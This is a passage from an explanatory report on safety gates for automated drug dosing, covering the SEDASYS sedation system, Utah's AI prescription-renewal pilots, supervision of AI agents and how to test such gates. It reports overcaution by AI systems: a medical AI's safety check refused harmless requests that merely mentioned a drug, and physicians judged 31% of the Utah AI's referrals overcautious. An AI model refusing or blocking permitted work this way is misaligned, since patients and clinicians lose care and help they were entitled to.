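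Staff could press a button for an extra dose even while the machine had stopped the infusion because the patient wasn't breathing. The machine warned them but didn't block the dose. Staff gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies in the trial, although the figure doesn't show how often they did so during an alarm. A gate that pauses an infusion should also control extra doses, or at least require staff to give a reason for them.

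The trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to SEDASYS or to the usual midazolam and opioid.

| Measure | SEDASYS | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| The same, upper-gut examination | 12% | 17% |
| Breathing pause of over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
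| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Breathing pauses were about as common in both groups, so the better oxygen levels may be due in large part to the extra oxygen that SEDASYS gave automatically when saturation fell. The two groups also received different drugs. The trial therefore supports the system and its drug as a whole, but can't show how much the automatic pauses in drug delivery helped.

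The last row counts 12 oversedated patients with SEDASYS and 5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, the FDA concluded that the system was associated with more episodes of deeper-than-intended sedation. On the day of the approval, Johnson & Johnson announced that the system "reduces risks associated with oversedation" (*FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System*, 2013). The oxygen results give some support to that claim, but the count of oversedated patients suggests the opposite.

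### Why SEDASYS left the market

The FDA approved SEDASYS only for places where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Gapinski (2016) quotes a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists who found it unclear whether this meant in the room, within minutes or somewhere in the building. The FDA's summary includes the words "on site" but no number of minutes.

Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson company that made SEDASYS, withdrew it in March 2016 and denied that safety was a reason. Gapinski points to weak sales and the way US insurers pay for these procedures. SEDASYS cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But the provider could bill separately, while the clinic had to pay for SEDASYS out of its fixed payment, so a clinic could lose money by using the cheaper option.

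The machine's design also limited its appeal. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) reports that the machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, that its dosing schedule was too slow for short procedures, and that moderate sedation didn't satisfy patients or doctors. Allowing automation only to reduce a dose is a good safety rule, but it means staff have to make every increase themselves.

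When Ethicon withdrew SEDASYS, a 2015 recall in the most serious class was still open, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a database of device recalls. Cleaning methods outside the instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit. The commercial explanation for the withdrawal is more convincing, because the damage seems fixable and a hospital that had used SEDASYS in more than 8,000 procedures told Gapinski that the company's decision was purely economic.

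### Acting at once or waiting for a person

The main argument for automatic intervention is speed, since nurses who adjust noradrenaline by hand can take half an hour to reach the target blood pressure. In a randomised trial of vasopressors that Sriram and colleagues cite, 68 to 69% of hourly pressure readings were outside the target range. Their own controller raised pigs' blood pressure by more than 15 mmHg in an average of 2.25 minutes. But it then kept the pressure on target only 57% of the time and never settled, perhaps partly because the animals were having surgery. A fast controller therefore still needs a limit on how much it can change the treatment.

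The argument for human confirmation is that a clinician may know what is about to happen. *Robotic Anesthesia* objects that SEDASYS couldn't adjust sedation in anticipation of the uncomfortable parts of a procedure. On a ward, a nurse may also know that a patient's breathing rate looks odd because he is eating.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such confirmation works. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for simulated patients, then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and would either stop or ask for senior help with 92%. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

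At these rates, if ten in every 1,000 proposed changes were unsafe, physicians would stop about eight of them, along with 287 safe changes. Blocking a safe change to a noradrenaline dose can itself do harm.

Real supervisors would probably catch fewer errors than the physicians in the study, because a third of the study's recommendations were unsafe, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians had no time pressure. The researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient. If a pump stopped for that long to wait for an answer, 87% of the noradrenaline would be gone.

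Confirmation also creates work for other people. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior ones 28%.

None of this shows how well people keep watching after months of uneventful use. The FDA's advisers on SEDASYS voted 10–0 that the person monitoring the patient should have no other task, and the FDA put this in the label. It also required a study of 866 patients to see whether trained users responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the anaesthesia restriction in place. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists the study as terminated, so the question apparently remains unanswered.

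The best compromise is to let the gate act alone only when waiting is more dangerous than acting and staff can easily reverse what it does. It could then pause an opioid when a patient's breathing fails, but not end a week of midazolam, which meets neither condition.

Many hospitals can't yet choose the automatic option. According to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, only 9 to 15% of US hospitals have linked their pumps to health records. A gate that isn't linked to the pump has to alert a person to change the rate, so the quality of its messages matters even more.

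### When two controllers conflict

A patient may have several automatic systems at once, such as one that controls sedation with propofol and another that controls blood pressure with noradrenaline. Propofol can lower blood pressure, so each time the first system raises its dose, the second may raise its own. Sedation and blood pressure can both stay on target while the doses of both drugs keep rising.

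Snider, Vega and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, built a program to coordinate two such systems for injured soldiers. One tightens a tourniquet on a bleeding limb, and the other gives fluid to restore blood pressure. The program reads the arterial pressure and the air pressure in the tourniquet cuff, and follows fixed priorities:

1. It tightens the tourniquet until the limb stops bleeding.
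2. It then gives fluid until mean arterial pressure reaches the target, about 95 mmHg in the tests.
3. After that, it checks every 15 seconds. It tightens the tourniquet again if the cuff has loosened, and restarts the fluid if pressure is below 85 mmHg. It can do both at once.

The order makes sense because fluid given first would partly leak out through the wound.

Snider and colleagues ran five scenarios three times each on a bench model with a pump, water and a silicone arm. The program restored the pressure in every scenario, including one that combined a loose tourniquet with internal bleeding. It detected a loosened tourniquet and began tightening it within 30 seconds. They did not test the program on animals or patients.

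In separate tests of the fluid controller, slower bleeding was harder to detect. The controller flags possible bleeding when pressure takes at least twice as long to rise as predicted, and then gives fluid at the maximum rate. In two of three runs, it had difficulty detecting a loss of 120 ml a minute until near the end, although that rate would drain 1.2 litres in ten minutes. A leaking fluid line could also slow the rise in pressure, so the gate should check that fluid is reaching the patient before attributing the slow rise to bleeding.

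The scenarios didn't include a real conflict, because a tight tourniquet and more fluid both help a bleeding patient. Snider and colleagues give fluid and ventilation as a harder case, because the fluid that supports blood pressure may make it more difficult to keep the patient breathing safely. They say the rules for such cases are still unclear. Until clinicians agree on them, a gate could block further increases by both controllers when their doses keep rising together, and alert someone. For noradrenaline, the block should allow enough of an increase to prevent collapse until help arrives.

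### The handover message and unanswered alarms

Half of the physicians in the study by Festor and colleagues wore eye-tracking glasses that worked well enough to give data. They looked more at the AI screen when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the patient's monitor or chart. A handover message should therefore contain the important facts instead of telling the doctor to look them up. For the running case, it could look like this:

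| Part of the message | Content at 14:00 |
|---|---|
| What changed | Creatinine is 150. It was 75 when you approved the infusion. |
| The treatment now | Opioid at 6 mg an hour since 08:00. The AI system can't raise it. |
| The patient now | Awake, 14 breaths a minute, mild pain |
| What is uncertain | The sample may be mislabelled. A repeat test is under way. |
| What will happen | Without a decision, the pump will drop to 3 mg an hour at 14:30. |
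| Your options | Keep 6 mg, reduce to 3 mg now, pause, or enter another plan |

Opening the message shouldn't stop the timer, because a doctor may read it while running to another patient. The gate should keep the timer running until someone makes a decision or accepts responsibility for making one by a stated time. If a clinician takes over the dosing, the AI system has to stop changing the rate, and the pump's screen should show who is in control.

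If nobody answers, the gate needs someone else to call.

| Time since alarm | Creatinine doubled, patient well | Six breaths a minute |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Block increases, message the day doctor | Pause the pump, sound the bedside alarm, page the nurse |
| 1 minute | Wait | Call the emergency team |
| 10 minutes | Call the covering doctor and the nurse in charge | Keep the pump paused, call the senior doctor |
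| 20 minutes | Call the senior doctor | Keep the pump paused |
| 30 minutes | Reduce to 3 mg an hour | Keep the pump paused |

The whole sequence has to finish before harm becomes likely. Each step should go to a different person by a different route, since a second message to a phone with a flat battery won't be seen either. The senior doctor is on the list because a nurse may not be able to change a colleague's mind. In the simulation, scripted comments from a nurse persuaded physicians to change their dose only 5% of the time. This was reassuring because the nurse was defending unsafe advice, but a nurse with a valid warning might also struggle to persuade them.

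### Who may restart the treatment

SEDASYS offers a good starting rule. After a mild alarm, the gate can restart the drug at a lower rate if the reading has recovered and the cause is clear. After a serious alarm, a clinician authorized to approve the treatment should decide whether to restart the drug. The AI system may request a restart but must not order one.

The clinician needs a measurement taken after the failure, an explanation of what went wrong and a record of how much drug the patient received. If a faulty sensor caused the failure, someone should check the replacement sensor against a second measurement. If the cause was slow breathing, one normal reading isn't enough, because someone may have just woken the patient. Naloxone can wear off before the opioid does, so staff have to keep watching after the patient seems to have recovered.

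The old rate may no longer be right, so restarting needs new permission. The software should also clear any integral windup that occurred while the signal was missing.

If a noradrenaline pump stops because of an equipment fault, the bedside nurse should be able to restart it immediately at the last safe rate and get the doctor's approval afterwards.

### What happens to the 14:00 infusion

The gate blocks dose increases, and at 14:00 it messages the day doctor, who is in the operating theatre and doesn't reply. At 14:10 it calls the covering doctor, who is with another patient, and at 14:20 the senior doctor, who doesn't answer either. At 14:30 the pump drops from 6 to 3 mg an hour, the fallback rate the day doctor approved that morning.

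On the earlier assumptions, the drug level, as a percentage of the intended one, would be:

| Time | Rate stays at 6 mg | Halved at 14:30 | Stopped at 14:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 16:00 | 101 | 85 | 69 |
| 20:00 | 138 | 90 | 43 |
| 08:00 next day | 184 | 98 | 11 |

Halving the rate doesn't reduce the patient's existing pain relief, because the drug level keeps rising slowly towards the intended level. Stopping the pump would leave her with less than half of that relief by the evening. The rate could have been halved as late as about 15:55 without the level passing 100% of the intended one, so the 30-minute sequence leaves a wide margin. That margin is useful because creatinine rises some time after kidney function falls, so clearance may be lower than the latest result suggests. If clearance has fallen to a quarter, even the halved rate of 3 mg an hour would eventually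 produce double the intended level.

The covering doctor arrives at 14:40. The patient is awake and breathing normally, so the doctor keeps the rate at 3 mg an hour, forbids the AI system to raise it and asks for hourly breathing checks. The gate issues a new permission that records the creatinine of 150 and expires at 16:00, when the repeat result is due.

If the repeat confirms the rise, the doctor can lower the rate further or change to an opioid that depends less on the kidneys. If it comes back at 76, somebody probably mixed up the samples. By then the drug level will be about 70% instead of the 84% it would have reached at the full rate, so the patient may be in more pain. The doctor can approve 6 mg an hour again, and the gate will issue a new permission.

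## Re-checking treatment that lasts for months

In the running case, a doctor reached the patient's bed 40 minutes after the creatinine result arrived. But someone who takes blood-pressure tablets at home may have a blood test once a year. Between tests, a gate can often check only pharmacy records and what the patient reports.

The gate also has less control over tablets than over a pump. It can block the next supply, but it can't stop a patient from taking tablets they already have. Shorter supplies let it catch problems sooner. If a problem is equally likely to start on any day and the gate checks only at renewal, the problem goes unnoticed for an average of 45 days with 90-day supplies and 15 days with 30-day supplies. But 30-day supplies mean about 12 renewals a year instead of four, and each renewal is another chance for the patient to run out.

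### How an AI system renews a prescription in Utah

The Utah pilot of AI renewals uses a system from the company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 medicines, including contraceptives, some blood thinners, and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, and the system may not start a new drug or change a dose.

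A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.
3. The AI system asks about the drug and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. It also asks about recent illness and whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests.
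4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

Conflicting information or signs of a complication should also lead to a referral. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued the renewal, and they can refer it too.

The same AI system asks the questions and judges whether the answers need a doctor's attention, so it does much of the safety checking on its own work. Once physicians stop reviewing each renewal in advance, the pharmacist is the main independent check. The agreement describes no check between renewals, so a new diagnosis in the second week of a 90-day supply does not trigger a review.

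| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

If 250 patients each renewed one of the 192 listed drugs, the average would be 1.3 patients per drug, so Phase 1 could end before a physician had reviewed any renewals of some drugs. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, instead reports 250 reviews for each class of medicine, which would be a much stronger test.

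Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often physicians agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who goes to hospital with kidney failure six weeks after a renewal may never tell Doctronic, so a safer arrangement would include contacting patients after each renewal or checking hospital records.

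### What pharmacy records leave out

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines the missing data. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not blood results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. The list of drugs can also mislead, because a prescription that a hospital doctor stopped last week may still look active.

Asking the patient fills only some of these gaps. Patients may not mention a new kidney disease diagnosis or realise that pregnancy affects the safety of their tablets. They also can't report a high potassium level, which often causes no symptoms.

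The memorandum defends the pilot partly on the grounds that its list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to square with the list itself, which includes lisinopril and spironolactone, two blood-pressure drugs that can raise potassium, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set from blood tests. The memorandum even proposes blood tests for some of the listed drugs:

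- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic: a blood test of salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90.
- **Apixaban and rivaroxaban**, which prevent blood clots, **and clopidogrel**, which stops platelets clumping: questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year. Current blood results would have to be on file before each release.
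- **Long-term prednisone**, a steroid: a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record or give them a free telehealth visit. It recommended only encouraging patients to accept one of these and recording the reason if they declined both. Its main concern was access, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A requirement limited to drugs that need blood tests would exclude far fewer people, and the rules proposed above partly establish one.

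### The first five months

The state released results for the first five months of the pilot, when a physician still reviewed every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

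Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and the reviewing physician would want more information about 65 of them. In Phase 3, those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 5 to 10% sample would include only three to seven of them.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favourable figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second physician approved it. This gives the system two chances to be judged right, though a second opinion is reasonable when doctors disagree. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

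The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the system collects enough information.

After about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because even if all 250 patients in Phase 1 had come through without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 80. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

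Doctronic's earlier evidence isn't much help in judging prescription renewals. The company compared its AI system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription.

### The case for automatic renewal

Supporters point out that running out of medicine harms patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. Those figures cover every reason for missing doses. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. He included patients who can't afford the drug in that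 share, so faster renewals could prevent only part of it.

The benefits for access and cost are more straightforward. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, compared with $39 for its video visits. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an ordinary appointment. Mello adds in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that renewals are unpaid work for overloaded prescribers and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She thinks the pilot should be analyzed carefully, not dismissed.

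Ordinary renewals also have weaknesses. In its memorandum, the state describes covering clinicians who approve queued requests with little review of recent results. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. But the state concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know their history. It also accepts that missing information matters most in long-term disease, which is what the pilot covers. A fair test would compare AI renewals with ordinary ones for similar patients, and the published agreement rates don't do that.

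### The objections

Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* summarises a paper by Gerke, Cohen and Parikh in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Gerke, a legal scholar, accepts that automatic refills may help some patients take their medicines, but argues that clinicians need to stay involved because people's health changes all the time. The paper adds that renewals can't fix other causes of missed doses, such as side effects or complicated regimens.

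Gerke also considers it dangerous to include drugs that need individualised doses. The state emphasises that Doctronic's system can't change treatment plans, but this only partly answers her concern. Renewing a prescription for 100 micrograms of levothyroxine means deciding that the dose is still right, and an unchanged dose can harm a patient whose thyroid has changed.

The pilot may break federal law, which requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise refills. Gerke reads that phrase as meaning a human, and Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot can therefore keep running, but whether it is lawful remains unsettled.

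The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected. In an April letter, it complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the Board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and kept the pilot going. This was a good answer for Phase 1, but the Board's concern about reassessing patients applies mainly to the later phases.

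### What changed during 2026

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in Phase 1, and the state had set up a joint working group with the Board. By November it had removed two drugs from the list, HealthDay reports.

In October the state approved another renewal pilot, from August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the pilot covers stable adults and that the software also screens for gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. Prescribers again start by reviewing refills before they are issued, and later review them afterwards. According to HealthDay, August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Requiring approval is better than moving to the next phase after a set number of patients, because regulators can first ask which drugs and problems the reviews have covered.

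Utah also signed agreements to test AI tools with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee this work. A health system has its own patients' blood results and diagnoses, so a renewal pilot there could avoid many of Doctronic's gaps.

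### When software changes the dose

Utah's pilots renew prescriptions but do not adjust long-term doses, which is harder. Automated insulin delivery systems already adjust doses, but their glucose sensors soon show the effect of each change. Heart failure drugs have no equivalent sensor, so after a dose increase the patient may feel well while potassium rises undetected until the next blood test. A system that adjusts these drugs should therefore wait for a blood test result after each increase before making another.

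Oversight also has to suit how often a drug's dose changes. A clinician could confirm every change to a heart-failure dose, because there are only a few, but an insulin pump adjusts too often for anyone to confirm each change. For insulin, the clinician sets limits in advance and reviews the record later. Adam Greene, a healthcare lawyer quoted in Clearwater's *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, says he is especially worried about an AI agent adjusting medication from glucose readings, because a mistake could be fatal.

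ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), is funding work on heart disease. Clearwater, a consultancy, says the programme aims to produce an AI agent that adjusts heart patients' medicines, appointments and diet by itself, with federal authorisation and a way for humans to override it.

ADVOCATE also plans a second AI agent to supervise the first. Like a gate, the supervisor would need some data of its own, such as pharmacy readings or laboratory results, because a faulty blood-pressure cuff at home could mislead both agents. The supervisor would also need a clinician to call when the two agents disagree.

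### How well language models review medicines

A language model could also check a patient's whole record for problems with their medicines. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, cite a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in which a model detected clinical issues with 100% sensitivity but completely resolved only 46.9% of cases. Its main failing was applying guidelines rigidly without considering the patient. For example, a model might recommend a stronger blood-pressure drug because a reading is above target, even though the patient is 88 and has fallen twice after standing up.

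These results suggest using a language model to trigger a re-check, with a clinician deciding what to do. High sensitivity alone isn't enough even for triggering re-checks, because a model that flagged every patient would also have 100% sensitivity. A designer also needs to know how many safe treatments the model flags.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco ran into a similar problem when they added a safety check to their medical AI system. The check looks for drugs that are unsafe for the patient's condition, such as lisinopril or a similar blood-pressure drug in pregnancy. When they applied it to every kind of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 percentage points in a test of 50 cases, because it refused harmless requests that only mentioned a drug. They then limited the check to outputs such as prescriptions and discharge instructions. The final system scored 0.63 on a benchmark of 525 clinical conversations,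 compared with 0.44 for answers written by physicians, but the benchmark grades written answers and doesn't track what happens to patients.

### A blood-pressure tablet from June to August

The patient and the limits in this example are invented. A 68-year-old man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. The drug can reduce kidney function and raise potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm at high levels. His last blood test, on 1 August last year, showed potassium of 4.6 millimoles per litre and creatinine of 90 micromoles per litre.

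His doctor has approved the drug, and the gate's permission depends on four facts: potassium no higher than 5.4, creatinine no higher than 117, a blood test within the past 12 months, and no other drug that raises potassium.

On 1 June he asks for a 90-day renewal. The software asks about dizziness, vomiting, diarrhoea and painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can strain the kidneys. It also asks for a recent blood-pressure reading. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's system can't measure blood pressure when a patient renews lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. If he has no cuff at home, the gate could ask for a reading at the pharmacy.

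His answers are reassuring, but his blood test will be a year old on 1 August, and a 90-day supply would last until the end of August. The gate therefore requests a new test and releases only a 60-day supply, which will run out at the end of July, before the current test expires.

**After a new prescription.** On 20 June a heart clinic prescribes spironolactone, which, like lisinopril, raises potassium. The gate receives the pharmacy record the same day and re-checks the lisinopril. If it checked only at renewal, this would happen nearly six weeks later. Doctors often combine the two drugs deliberately, so the gate doesn't block either one. It prompts the clinic to confirm that it knew about the lisinopril, and brings the blood test forward to 27 June.

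**After an abnormal result.** The test shows potassium of 6.1 and creatinine of 125. The gate withdraws the permission and sends the pharmacy an instruction not to supply more, but the man still has about a month's tablets at home, so someone has to speak to him to stop him taking them. The gate alerts the on-call clinician, who phones him, tells him which tablets to stop and arranges an urgent repeat test and a heart tracing. The potassium result could be falsely high, because potassium can leak out of blood cells in a damaged sample, but waiting to find out is too dangerous.

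If the patient doesn't answer, someone has to try another number and eventually go to his home. The gate should collect a second contact when the treatment starts, since there is no nurse in charge to call. His doctor could also give him written fallback instructions in advance, much as a pump stores a fallback. For example, they could say to pause the tablets and call the clinic if he is vomiting and can't keep fluids down.

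Suppose instead that he never has the blood test. The gate sets a deadline when it requests the test and treats a missed deadline as a trigger, because if it only waited for a result, it would do nothing.

| Date | Gate's response if there is still no result |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Search other laboratories' records, and message the patient with the nearest place to have the test |
| 30 June | Ask a nurse to phone him and find out what went wrong |
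| 2 July | Ask the clinician whether he should keep taking both drugs without a test |
| 10 July | If the clinician continued treatment, ask again and plan the next supply |

The nurse's call matters because a missing result has several possible causes. The patient may have had the test at a hospital that uses a different record system, or he may have no transport. A third reminder to his phone wouldn't solve either problem.

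Refusing the next renewal would be a poor substitute for these steps. It would come a month too late to protect him from high potassium, and would then leave his blood pressure untreated. Refusing to renew apixaban could be worse, because stopping the drug suddenly raises the risk of a stroke. Utah's proposal to require current blood results before each release would need a safeguard against such gaps in treatment. The gate could check for the result three weeks before the tablets run out, which would leave time to arrange a test or for a clinician to approve a short supply.

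## Testing and approving the gate

The gate in the running case worked because every limit was sensible and every link functioned. A real hospital has to check beforehand whether its own gate meets both conditions. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* recommends moving from bench simulation to small controlled trials and then to monitoring in everyday use. For a gate, this sequence can be adapted into six stages, which reveal most faults before they can reach a patient.

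### Hazards and simulated patients

The team begins with a hazard analysis, a list of what could go wrong and how badly. In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA sorts hazards by whether they come from the patient, the device or the people using it. For the opioid infusion, these could include failing kidneys, a frozen oximeter and a nurse who visits less often because the screen always looks normal. The FDA also recommends comparing the device with current care. If doctors now assess the whole patient but the device will use only one measurement, the team should ask what that measurement leaves out.

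*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on validating AI agents, proposes linking each hazard to a requirement, a test, a check during use and a safety claim. In the running case, the hazard is an opioid dose that no longer suits the patient's kidney function. The requirement might be that the gate re-checks the infusion within a minute of an abnormal creatinine result. The team tests this with a simulated result, and the gate's log shows whether it continues to meet the requirement on the ward. If the laboratory changes its software, the safety claim lapses until someone repeats the test.

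The team next tests the gate on simulated patients, covering thousands of combinations of weight, kidney function and drug sensitivity, including ones too dangerous to try on real people. The FDA notes that the model used for testing will generally differ from the one used for design, and recommends checking the testing model against data that wasn't used to build it. If the gate and the simulated patients both use the one-compartment formula, the test can check the gate's arithmetic for expiry times but can't show whether the formula fits real patients.

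A language-model agent can take different steps from the same starting point, so the team should run each case several times, with the notes worded differently. They should check that the gate keeps the agent's actions within safe limits in every run.

### Deliberate faults

In the third stage, the team connects the real gate and pump to a computer that simulates the patient, then deliberately introduces faults. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. The FDA cautions that the test equipment adds its own delays, which the team has to measure and allow for.

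| Fault | How to create it | Correct response in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | Block the gate's renewals | The pump runs until its permission expires, then follows the stored fallback |
| Frozen sensor | Resend one breathing rate with new timestamps | The gate rejects the reading as stale and calls a nurse |
| Wrong patient | Swap two patients' monitors | The gate detects that the pulse readings disagree and asks staff to check both patients |
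| Late result | Deliver the 06:30 creatinine after the 14:00 one | The gate logs it but keeps using the newer sample |

The team should also combine faults, for instance by cutting the network just as the simulated patient's breathing slows. The vasopressor review points out that real failures often interact.

If the gate relies on a pump that is already on sale, the FDA recommends looking at that pump's recalls and incident reports. The team could reproduce several realistic faults from the Novum IQ and Alaris notices described earlier, including a pump delivering less than it reports.

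These tests show how the gate responds to a fault but not how often the fault will happen on a ward. Their results also apply only to the equipment tested. A controller that is stable with one monitor and pump may be unsafe with a pair that has longer delays, so a hospital should repeat the timing tests on its own network.

### Past records and silent running

The fourth stage is to replay old patient records through the gate, which must receive each item at the time staff could first have seen it. If a nurse took blood at 13:10 and the laboratory reported the result at 14:00, the gate must not receive the result until 14:00, or it will seem 50 minutes faster than it is.

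A replay of real patient records gives the first realistic count of false alarms. The 42-case replay described earlier can't, because its cases were invented. But no replay can show whether the gate would have helped. If the gate would have halved a patient's dose at 14:30, every breathing rate recorded after that was still measured on the full dose, so the record can't show how she would have done on half.

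In silent running, the gate receives live data during normal care and logs what it would have done, but it can't alert staff or control a pump. This exposes problems that cleaned-up old records don't show, such as results that arrive twice or a connection that drops every night during backups. Silent running doesn't show how nurses and doctors would respond to the gate. The hospital also has to decide in advance when researchers must alert the care team, since a researcher who sees that a patient's breathing is failing has to do more than record it.

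### Supervised use

The gate should begin with powers whose mistakes staff can easily correct. It could notify staff for the first few weeks, then block dose increases as well, and only later reduce or pause a drug.

The FDA recommends collecting data on what users do during clinical studies, especially when something fails and the device enters its fallback. If a design's safety depends on a nurse stepping in, the manufacturer should show that nurses do step in. The FDA also suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience failed alarms and their own overtrust. This seems more useful than a warning in a manual, because a person who has missed a silent failure once is more likely to look for the next one.

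A randomised comparison is worthwhile at this stage. In ELAIA-1, the extra deaths at two hospitals would have been hard to notice without a usual-care group. But a trial large enough to compare alarms and workload will usually be too small to rule out a rare fatal failure.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Harmful time before detection | Time the patient spends beyond a safe limit before the gate responds |
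| Missed events | Share of dangerous changes to which the gate doesn't respond in time |
| False alarms | Alerts that needed no action, per patient-day |
| Unnecessary interruptions | Pauses or dose cuts the patient didn't need, per 100 patient-days |
| Response time | Time from the alert to a clinician's decision |
| Overrides | Share of the gate's decisions that staff reverse, and how many reversals were right |
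| Safe recovery | Share of failures after which treatment resumes under a valid permission without harm, and the time this takes |

A patient-day is one patient treated for one day. The people who decide which events were dangerous and which interruptions were unnecessary should not see the gate's output first, or they may count an event only because the gate flagged it.

In the running case, suppose the safe limit is 120% of the intended drug level. On the earlier assumptions, the level passes that limit at about 17:52 if the infusion is unchanged. If the gate acts on the creatinine result at 14:00, there is no harmful time. If a doctor first sees an alert at 18:00, there are about eight minutes of harmful time, and if a nurse notices slow breathing at 20:00, there are more than two hours. The team can calculate harmful time exactly in a simulation but can only estimate it on a ward.

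A gate that detects 98 of 100 dangerous changes may have missed the two that were fatal. Mirto and colleagues recommend reporting the number of missed events in the most severe category separately, and treating any number above zero as unacceptable.

### What time in range can hide

Studies of automatic dosing often report the average time in the target range, which can hide a brief but fatal failure. Suppose a trial treats 100 patients for 24 hours each, and their blood pressure is on target 97% of the time. If the gate then misses a stopped pump, one patient's pressure could collapse for 30 minutes and the patient could die. That half hour is out of 2,400 patient-hours, so the average would fall only from 97.00% to 96.98%, which still rounds to 97%.

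The vasopressor review adds that blood pressure can swing up and down even when time in range is good, and that a low median error can hide short, dangerous excursions. It recommends reporting these measures alongside counts of signal loss, communication faults and overrides. A trial should also report the longest and deepest excursion in any patient, because averages can hide how bad the worst case was.

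The average also doesn't show the work staff did to achieve it. In heart surgery, a system called CLAPS kept blood pressure within 20% of target for 79.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% under manual control. But according to the review, CLAPS needed extensive setup before each operation and constant oversight during surgery.

### No failures in 300 patient-days

Suppose a hospital uses the gate for 300 patient-days and has no harmful failure. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the chance of a harmful failure on any one day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of 300 days without one is:

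(1 − p)^300

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

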